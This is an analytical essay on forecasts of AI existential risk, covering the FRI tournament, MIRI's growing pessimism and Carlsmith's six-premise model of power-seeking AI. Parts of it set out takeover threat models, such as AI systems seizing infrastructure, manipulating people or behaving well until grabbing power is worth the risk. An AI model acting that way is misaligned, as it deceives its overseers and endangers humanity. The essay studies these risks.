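The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that "few minds were changed" over four months of discussion, even among the most active participants. Former participants blamed the format, in which replies often took more than a week, many people wrote their notes in haste, and teams consisted mostly of anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

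In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote that the result would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to get embarrassing feedback. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

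Another possible explanation doesn't require anyone to reason badly. The most and least worried participants agreed closely on 45 shorter-run indicators while disagreeing about extinction. If both sides expect roughly the same events over the next few years, those events can provide little evidence about which side is right. A follow-up study brought together committed sceptics and people worried about AI, whose estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* reports that one of the best short-term questions found was expected to narrow that gap by only about one percentage point.

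Participants did change their short-run forecasts in response to new results. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, because they had failed to anticipate Minerva. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's comparison of 12.7% with 50.3% as a warning against underestimating progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some teams argued that fast recent progress was a reason to expect advanced AI soon, while others replied that scaling might stop working and that forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Participants could accept the MATH results without considering them relevant to the risk of extinction by 2100.

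The tournament doesn't show that people outside the AI-risk circle all rejected short timelines. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts, who were the more worried group, came partly from that circle. The very low figures also call for caution, because when the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. The effect may be much weaker for experienced forecasters, but the tournament didn't test that.

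### The forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. One of these questions was about QuALITY, a test of comprehension of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
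|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The last column can serve as likelihood ratios for choosing between the two groups' views of AI. All four outcomes depended on the same improvement in language models, so the ratios should not be multiplied as if the outcomes were independent, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Treating the outcomes as a single event gives a ratio between two and four. Someone who had trusted the groups equally would then be 67% to 80% confident in the experts. Since the AI experts also expected AGI sooner, their better forecasts are real but limited evidence for earlier dates.

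Most of this evidence comes from models released after the 2022 papers, so it does not show that those papers already justified those dates. It also does not show how great the danger was. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and the institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology, predicting that green hydrogen would be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, so they had not underestimated technology in general.

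By 2026 the superforecasters had apparently moved closer to the experts on dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a separate project in which both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median dates were 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047 for the superforecasters, about twice what the tournament's superforecasters gave for 2050, though the people and the definition of AGI were different.

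## How much of MIRI's pessimism predates 2022

In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares, who was not yet MIRI's executive director, saw only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. In July 2022 he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at more than 90%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the later one also accounts for the chance that nobody builds AGI within the lifetimes of people then alive, but his outlook was much the same.

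The 2014 number comes from a newspaper's paraphrase of Soares. Bensinger cited it in his April 2022 comment on Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post, assuming that the paraphrase was accurate. The same article quoted MIRI as saying that only five people in the world were working to keep AI friendly. MIRI explained that it got "five" by adding up most of the working time of four researchers, three of them its own, and small contributions from others. With so few people working on the problem, even someone who didn't think AGI was near could doubt that they would solve it.

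Bensinger recalled that Soares's estimate of humanity's chances rose from 5% to double digits after a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where Soares was impressed by the spirit of cooperation and by how well some key people understood the situation. Soares lowered his estimate when the political situation got worse and when he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. In Bensinger's account, all these changes were responses to people and politics rather than to any AI system.

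### The failed research programme

In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that would not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train neural networks. Soares hoped that systems built this way would be easier to align. At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself.

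MIRI was more concerned about time than money. Soares wrote that they had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how far off they thought AGI might be, so their expectations about dates were already making them more pessimistic in 2020. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 earlier that year may have influenced those expectations, but the update doesn't mention it. Lack of money doesn't explain the failure, since MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year and had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

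MIRI said that even after its own approach had failed, its research leaders were still quite pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from anyone.

### What five members of staff answered in 2021

In May 2021 Bensinger surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The second question asked how likely it was that "the overall value" of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, compared with a median of 30% for the whole survey.

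These figures cover more than the risk of extinction. One respondent from the wider group pointed out that even a future far better than the present would count if it could have been drastically better. Another, who answered 96%, did have "instant death" in mind, but would have said about 85% if the question excluded cases where the people deploying the system didn't care what happened. The sample is also small. Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

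Even so, MIRI's staff disagreed widely. The least pessimistic of the five answered 66%, or odds of about 2 to 1, and the most pessimistic answered 98%, or 49 to 1, so their odds differed by a factor of about 25. Bensinger cited these results in April 2022 to refute the idea that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. He added that he didn't think the range of views had changed much since the survey.

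He had overestimated concern outside MIRI. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI and four other organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical safety problems. In the survey, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations gave more than 10% on a similar question. He thought the gap partly reflected changes in the field since 2017. If so, some of the field had become less worried while MIRI's leaders became more worried.

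### Most of the 2022 case, in September 2021

Yudkowsky answered questions one afternoon in early September 2021 in an online chat with invited guests, nearly all anonymous. The transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), appeared on 11 November. It contains his earlier use of the "dignity" phrase and short versions of many of the arguments he made in 2022.

| Subject | September 2021 | 2022 |
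|---|---|---|
| Dignity | People should try to "die with more dignity" so that they can use a favourable surprise if one comes | The theme of the April post |
| Chris Olah's research | "far too little done far too late" | Worthwhile but too slow (April) |
| Careless rivals | Someone else builds an AGI between three months and two years after the first, perhaps with stolen code | Facebook's laboratory follows about a year later (April); five other groups can destroy the world within two years (June) |
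| Correcting a system by training | A system trained to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 would probably work out the truth as it became more capable | The same argument with 222 + 222 = 555 (June) |
| Checking an AI's work | People can't reliably tell what proteins made from an AI's DNA sequences will do | No output that people can check is powerful enough to save the world (June) |
| Safety researchers | They choose projects that they know will succeed and produce a paper | The same complaint (June) |

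One guest asked Yudkowsky whether his outlook was grim mainly for technical or social reasons. He said technical, because nobody knew how to align a system powerful enough for a pivotal act.

Others were already disagreeing with Yudkowsky. An anonymous guest expected designers to notice if a system tended to manipulate people, because the fault would show up while the system was still weak. Steve Omohundro was much more optimistic and thought mathematical proof could constrain intelligent systems. That November Yudkowsky had a longer exchange with Rohin Shah, which MIRI published on 2 March 2022 as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022). Shah agreed that systems able to make high-impact plans were frightening, but he was more hopeful for three reasons. Partial safeguards could raise the level of intelligence at which a system becomes deadly, the system might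 end up with good enough goals without much effort, and people would coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest projects. Christiano's reply in June 2022 continued a dispute that was at least seven months old.

### Early dates for AGI

MIRI's leaders also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. The September transcript opens with an extract from Soares's response to a report by Joe Carlsmith, where Soares gave AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2070. He didn't break this down by year, but if the chance were the same every year, it would be just under 4% a year, with a median of about 2039. Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2040, even after she revised it in August 2022.

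In 2021, Soares thought that AI had probably advanced further since 1970 than it still had to go. Fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was distant because computers could not recognise images, play Go or StarCraft, or help programmers. Computers could do all of these by 2021, and he thought the remaining obstacles people named were intangible. He also considered estimates like Cotra's conservative, since he didn't expect human-level intelligence to need as much computation as a human brain uses.

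He had tried to adjust his expectations until AI progress was faster than he expected about as often as it was slower, and he ended up expecting rapid progress. This limits how much the results of 2022 could have changed his views.

Yudkowsky rarely gave dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected AI earlier than Cotra did, and his bet with Caplan implied even odds for 2030, though he was not entirely serious. The bet is weak evidence of his real estimate, also because Caplan paid upfront, which gave Yudkowsky use of the money for years regardless of what he believed.

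In December 2021 Yudkowsky published a long attack on AI forecasts based on biology, including Cotra's. He argued that brains and machines may use computation so differently that how much a brain needs is a poor guide to how much an AI needs. Astral Codex Ten illustrated this kind of objection with a Victorian scientist who notes that the Moon travels through space, measures it, and predicts that people will have spaceships when shipyards can build something as large. On this view, the agreement of several biological estimates on a date near 2050 is not strong evidence for that date.

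### The AI results that had moved them

Yudkowsky changed his mind in response to AI systems, but the ones he discussed came before 2022. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, from October 2017, he compared AlphaGo with Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He thought Deep Blue had mostly shown that a machine could play chess well with methods useless for anything else. AlphaGo used more general methods. He wrote that he had "updated significantly" towards thinking that the human brain's general learning ability was easier to match with gradient descent and a lot of hardware than he had believed.

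The same essay explains why Yudkowsky would have been slow to treat a single week's papers as decisive. At a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. The latest result was then between 50 and 60%, and a paper soon afterwards reported scores of up to 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that even experts could not forecast two years ahead with much confidence. He expected that after each breakthrough, people would still not know how many more were needed to reach AGI.

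By September 2021 Yudkowsky had been surprised again. He found it "very unpleasantly surprising" how simple a system's design could be and still generalise, and how fast such systems improved with more computing power. Years earlier, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that AI could gain abilities very quickly, and he now thought events had gone even further in that direction than he had argued. Less alarmingly, if scaling alone could take a system to roughly human ability, the world might stay at that level for a while before any AI began to improve itself rapidly. AlphaFold 2 did not surprise him in the same way, because he had said in 2008 that a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and a far weaker system had now done it.

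In the chat, Yudkowsky said he expected an AGI to resemble MuZero more than GPT-3, because GPT-3 "doesn't scale". MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games without being given their rules. He probably meant that a trained GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, while MuZero can search for longer before it moves. That reading fits with what he had just said about computing power. But if he meant that larger language models would improve little, PaLM and Minerva were evidence against him and gave him a good reason to change his view in 2022.

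Yudkowsky's main posts of 2022 don't record such a change. The April post and the list of lethalities cite no results from that year, and neither do Soares's summer essays. If either man mentioned PaLM in a comment or an interview, that would show he had noticed it, and perhaps that it had made him somewhat gloomier. But PaLM could not explain opinions that both men had already published in 2021.

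MIRI said in its January 2024 strategy update that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. GPT-3.5 was the basis of the first ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022, after all the statements of that spring and summer. These staff already had short timelines, but the two models made it seem more plausible to them that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years until AGI, although one said 52.

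### Why they spoke so openly in 2022

Bensinger said in April 2022 that he didn't know exactly why Yudkowsky had written the "death with dignity" post when he did. He guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had gone over the years from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier" and had become less confident about which actions would help. He thought this had led them to believe that humanity's chances depended more on candid conversation and on having more people who thought clearly about the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed his comment, which gives the guess more weight than an outsider's theory, though they could be wrong about their own motives.

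The way MIRI spent its time supports the guess. From 2017 to 2020, its leaders prioritized research and kept most of it private. In 2021 and 2022, after the main project had failed, they looked for better plans, talked with other researchers and wrote up their background views. Someone who followed only MIRI's publications would have seen a few quiet years and then a burst of pessimism, and might reasonably have looked for a recent event to explain it.

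Some readers concluded that MIRI had given up. Bensinger later called this false, but accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares saw no technical programme promising enough to work on themselves. He said MIRI's leaders didn't know what to do and would eagerly pursue a good idea if someone had one. In 2023, three people were still working full-time on part of the 2017 research, and others were continuing MIRI's older theoretical work.

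Another possible explanation is that new models had made people more willing to listen. The alarm over PaLM shows that some LessWrong readers were unusually worried in April 2022, which may have helped the June list attract so much argument. Nobody measured readers' receptiveness before and after, so the size of this effect is unknown. But PaLM can't explain why MIRI's leaders began to speak more openly, because the first transcript appeared almost five months before Google announced the model.

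Yudkowsky was not looking for a mass audience at the time. In the September chat, a guest asked about creating enough public fear to make all AI projects difficult. Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would achieve if everyone died afterwards. He also thought officials might use the fear to argue for building their own AGI first. He published both of his 2022 posts on LessWrong, where many readers already took the danger seriously. His gradual despair about research and belief in candour explain the timing better than the new models do, although the models may explain some of the attention the posts received.

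### From research to politics

Yudkowsky's attitude to the public changed in 2023. In March he wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. According to MIRI, it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. In an interview soon afterwards, he said he had assumed the idea had no popular support, but that he might have been wrong. He also thought it would be undignified not even to try to say what ought to be done.

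MIRI's January 2024 update made this its strategy. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

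MIRI said it made the change because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its public statements had gone better than expected. Bourgon had attended a US Senate forum, which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

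Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with its new priorities. She wrote in a footnote that research was the organisation's greater strength in the medium to long term. She expected more from giving technical evidence to government advisers and the heads of AI laboratories than from hoping for substantial regulation within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky had moved further from technical work than the new strategy did. They thought people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting alignment.

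MIRI described the situation as bleak, but slightly less bleak than a year earlier because of the public response. Soares's estimate had risen after the Puerto Rico conference for a similar reason.

The leaders' public position has changed little since. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers in which "it" means superhuman AI. Like the June 2022 list, the book's title is about what will happen if somebody builds such a system, and gives no date. A reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* asked for concrete reasons to give to MIRI rather than to other organisations. In 2026 Yudkowsky was still defending his claim that humanity will get only one critical try.

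## Whether nearer dates make catastrophe more likely

The writer who raised the alarm in April hoped that limits on computing power would delay AGI by a decade, assuming that it would be less dangerous if it came later. Many people who shortened their timelines in 2022 also became more worried, but the claim that AGI will come sooner is separate from the claim that it is more dangerous. A report by Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, lets readers change their estimate of one without changing the other.

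### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans to achieve objectives, and understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people. They need not do the full range of human work, so in that respect his definition is less demanding than AGI.

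Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
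| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

He would have added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident. He called the numbers unstable and subjective. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which announced the report to other effective altruists, he said the report gave his own views, not Open Philanthropy's.

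Lifland (2022), in *Review of Joseph Carlsmith, 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, described the scheme as a six-step process "from timelines to catastrophe". The timeline is the first step. The other five multiply to 7.9%, which is the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if the systems arrive by then:

*chance of catastrophe = chance of arrival × 7.9%.*

In his 2021 response to Carlsmith's report, Soares gave AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2070. If Carlsmith had used that figure for his first premise and kept his other estimates, his total would have risen from 5.1% to only 6.7%. If he had treated the systems' arrival as certain, it would have risen to 7.9%.

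### The higher estimate of May 2022

In May 2022 Carlsmith added notes to the report, in which he wrote that his estimate had gone up since April 2021 and was now ">10%". He gave no reason, no upper limit and no new figures for the premises. He added the notes after Google announced PaLM, but he mentioned no AI system in them, and he could have changed his mind at any time in the previous thirteen months.

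Earlier arrival can't explain the rise if the other five figures stayed the same, because even if arrival were certain, the total would be only 7.9%. The extra point or two makes little difference. Even if he had added the full two points, and they grew in proportion to the chance of arrival, he would have needed to put that chance at 91% to reach 10%.

A change of about ten points is more plausible. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2050 rose by that much between 2020 and August 2022, and Carlsmith might have moved by a similar amount, since he had based his 65% partly on recent investigations at Open Philanthropy. The table shows how large the risk after arrival would then have to be.

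| Chance of arrival by 2070 | Total if the risk after arrival is 7.9% | Risk after arrival needed for a total of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5.1% | 15.4% |
| 75% | 5.9% | 13.3% |
| 85% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| 100% | 7.9% | 10% |

Raising his probabilities for the third, fourth and fifth premises by ten points each, and for arrival to 75%, gives a total of 10.7%, so he would not have needed to change his mind dramatically about any one premise.

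He might also have changed how he combined the probabilities. He had warned that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises already being true, so they treat the steps as less closely connected than they are. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each added premise lowers the product. Correcting for either bias would raise the final estimate without any news about AI. He had also tried to allow for the possibility that he was wrong because detailed stories about the future usually are, and because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Giving those doubts less weight would also raise the estimate.

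The notes don't show which of these happened, so they are poor evidence that the spring's results made AI look more dangerous, though those results may have contributed.

### What a deadline does to the numbers

The calculation holds the last five premises fixed, but they also have a deadline of 2070. A system that arrives in 2060 has ten years to cause a catastrophe before the deadline, while one that arrives in 2040 has thirty. If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophe were 0.5% in each year after arrival, the chance by 2070 would be about 5% for the later arrival and 14% for the earlier one, although the systems are equally dangerous. Carlsmith acknowledged that a later deadline would raise his numbers.

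So part of the extra risk from a nearer date comes from catastrophes that would otherwise have happened after the deadline. That matters to anyone who hopes to be alive in 2070, but it doesn't show that humanity is less likely to survive in the long run.

The effect also depends on which deadline a person cares about. Cotra's revision in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* was much larger for 2036 than for 2050. If the risk of catastrophe after AGI arrives is 7.9% whatever the arrival date, the revision raises the chance of catastrophe following an arrival by 2036 from 1.2% to 2.8%, but for arrivals by 2050 it raises the chance only from about 4.0% to 4.7%. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive eventually, and who counts all future catastrophes equally, has no reason to change their overall estimate of the risk unless the arrival date affects how dangerous AGI is.

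### Less time to prepare

The obvious reason to expect nearer dates to make catastrophe more likely is that they leave less time for alignment research. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to make a system fully safe, but added that fifty years was a long time to make progress. Slow progress was part of the reason MIRI's leaders gave up on their main project in 2020.

More time also gives the world more chances to learn from failures. Carlsmith expected a good number of harmful but containable failures before any that did a trillion dollars of damage. In these, AI systems might steal money, manipulate people or seize control of infrastructure. He thought such failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to a large drop in nuclear power use in countries like the United States. He also thought that in 1950 he would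 have predicted far more use and spread of nuclear weapons than the world had seen by 2021.

Competition makes such responses harder. If a safe system costs more or does less than a risky one, careful developers fall behind unless everyone accepts the same limits. Carlsmith expected less responsible developers to use dangerous systems first and pressure the rest to follow. The example of climate change made him pessimistic about international cooperation, and a nearer date would leave less time to negotiate.

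His most direct remarks about lost time, however, concern how fast AI improves once it is powerful, rather than when it arrives. AGI could arrive in 2030 and take twenty years to become able to overpower humanity, or arrive in 2060 and gain that ability within months. The later arrival would give people more time for research beforehand but much less experience with dangerous systems. Early arrival and fast improvement go together if they have the same cause. Cotra's main reason for an earlier date was that AI might automate its own development, which would also shorten the time between useful systems and ones that could overpower humanity.

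Extra years help only if people use them. One of Cotra's readers expected them not to, because people stop regarding an ability as intelligent once a machine has it. GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had not served as warnings, and this reader expected no serious calls for regulation until AGI existed. The reader thought it was lucky that the bombing of Hiroshima had served as a warning before there were many nuclear weapons or power plants. The public response to AI in 2023, which surprised MIRI, suggests that the reader was too pessimistic about calls for regulation, though perhaps not about how effective the regulation would be. But more time may not bring a warning either, because, as Carlsmith pointed out, a misaligned system with long-term goals could behave well long after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk of getting caught.

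Some people with short timelines feared a point of no return, after which nothing anyone did could prevent disaster. One reader thought the first hugely popular AI product would mark it. Cotra saw no such point. She thought changing course just became harder over time, and that even very late some options could technically work, such as shutting down every data centre. On this more modest view, each lost year makes survival a little less likely.

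How much lost time raises someone's estimate of the risk also depends on how high that estimate already is. If losing ten years halved the odds of survival, Christiano's 20% estimate would rise to 33%, while the 99% he attributed to Yudkowsky would rise only to 99.5%.

### Why an early AGI might be less dangerous

Lowering her bar for transformative AI shortened Cotra's timeline more than any other change, but it also gave her some hope. A coding model that meets the lower bar may still have trouble with unfamiliar tasks, such as taking over the world. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she described this as the biggest strategic change she was considering. She thought limited and uncreative systems might produce a great deal of alignment research in the last months or year before anyone built a system capable of taking over, but she wasn't sure how realistic this was. Christiano's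 optimism depended on a similar hope.

On this argument, calendar time matters less than the amount of research done before the dangerous systems appear. If AI makes both alignment work and AI development ten times faster, one year produces as much of each as ten years did before, so the shorter interval doesn't reduce the amount of alignment work done. But if people must check the alignment work and can't check it any faster, alignment falls behind. One of Cotra's readers suggested that making the research systems honest and transparent would become a priority, because people would depend on them to align their successors.

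An early AGI would also probably resemble systems that researchers can already study. Carlsmith noted that timelines can affect how much evidence existing systems provide about future risks. If AGI arrives within ten years, today's experiments may apply to it, but researchers preparing for AGI in 2060 can't know what kind of system to expect. An AGI that grew out of the language models of 2022 might also reason in steps that people could supervise, as Christiano hoped. Even so, researchers might not understand a familiar design well.

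If AGI comes early, fewer organisations might be able to build a dangerous system, too. If chips and knowledge of the algorithms keep spreading, as Yudkowsky argued, the longer AGI takes, the more groups will be able to build it soon after the first. How many groups can build an early AGI depends on why it comes early. Few rivals can follow a company that gets there by spending far more than anyone else, but many can if training turns out to be cheap. Cotra considered cheap training unlikely, but admitted that moving her dates earlier had to make it somewhat more likely.

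People might also work harder if they think there is less time. Cotra expected to be more forceful about urgency when recruiting people to AI safety. She expected less effect on grants, since Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI risk but lacked the staff to find and assess projects. A participant in the later discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* doubted that Open Philanthropy's longer timelines had made much difference to its technical grants. The participant argued that grant-makers tend to concentrate on cases where AGI comes early because those are easier to influence. Extra effort therefore seems unlikely to make up for many lost years.

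Given these arguments, an early AGI is probably somewhat more dangerous than a late one, because alignment research and international agreements take time however capable the first systems are. Nobody in the exchange measured how much more dangerous it would be. Even if a nearer date doubled Carlsmith's estimate of the risk after AGI arrives, the result would be about 16%, still far from Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

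### Similar dates and very different risks

The reader who noticed that Cotra, MIRI's researchers and Metaculus forecasters gave similar median years concluded that disagreements about dates were not "very cruxy" within effective altruism, meaning that other disagreements did not depend much on them. The reader would have found it strange for AGI to take much more than 70 years, but not especially strange for it to arrive in one year or in sixty. The reader thought debates about timelines had been useful mainly because they exposed disagreements about other things, such as machine learning and how to forecast. Cotra agreed that more of their value within the community came from this. The forum post *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* similarly argues that timeline work has already achieved much of its easy benefit, which was getting people to take AGI this century seriously.

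In 2022, Cotra's median, the Metaculus forecast and a rough median estimated from Soares's 85% all fell around 2040. Yudkowsky may have been an exception, judging by the half-serious bet on 2030 that Astral Codex Ten described. The agreement was partly recent, because Cotra's median had been about ten years later in 2020. People with the same median may still disagree about the chance that AGI arrives within five years.

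Swapping the estimates shows where the larger disagreement lay. The table combines Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates of AGI's arrival with two estimates of the danger, one from Carlsmith and one from an imagined pessimist who thinks catastrophe is 95% likely by 2070 if AGI arrives by then.

| Chance of arrival by 2070 | Total with Carlsmith's 7.9% | Total with the pessimist's 95% |
|---|---|---|
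| 65% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% | 62% |
| 85% (Soares) | 6.7% | 81% |

Changing the arrival figure multiplies the total by 1.3, while changing the view of the danger multiplies it by 12.

The 2022 forecasting tournament shows the same pattern. The few AI experts who forecast AGI were only somewhat more confident than the superforecasters that it would exist by 2100, but the AI experts' median chance that AI would nearly wipe out humanity by then was about eight times as high. Machine-learning researchers' combined forecast also moved much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the share who were seriously worried did not rise.

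A commenter under *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* had heard that MIRI's timelines had barely changed in five years, because AI had advanced about as fast as its staff expected. This is hearsay, but if it is true, MIRI's leaders did not grow gloomier because of a new forecast. They could still have grown gloomier as time passed, because they had about five fewer years left to prepare and MIRI's main research project had failed in the meantime.
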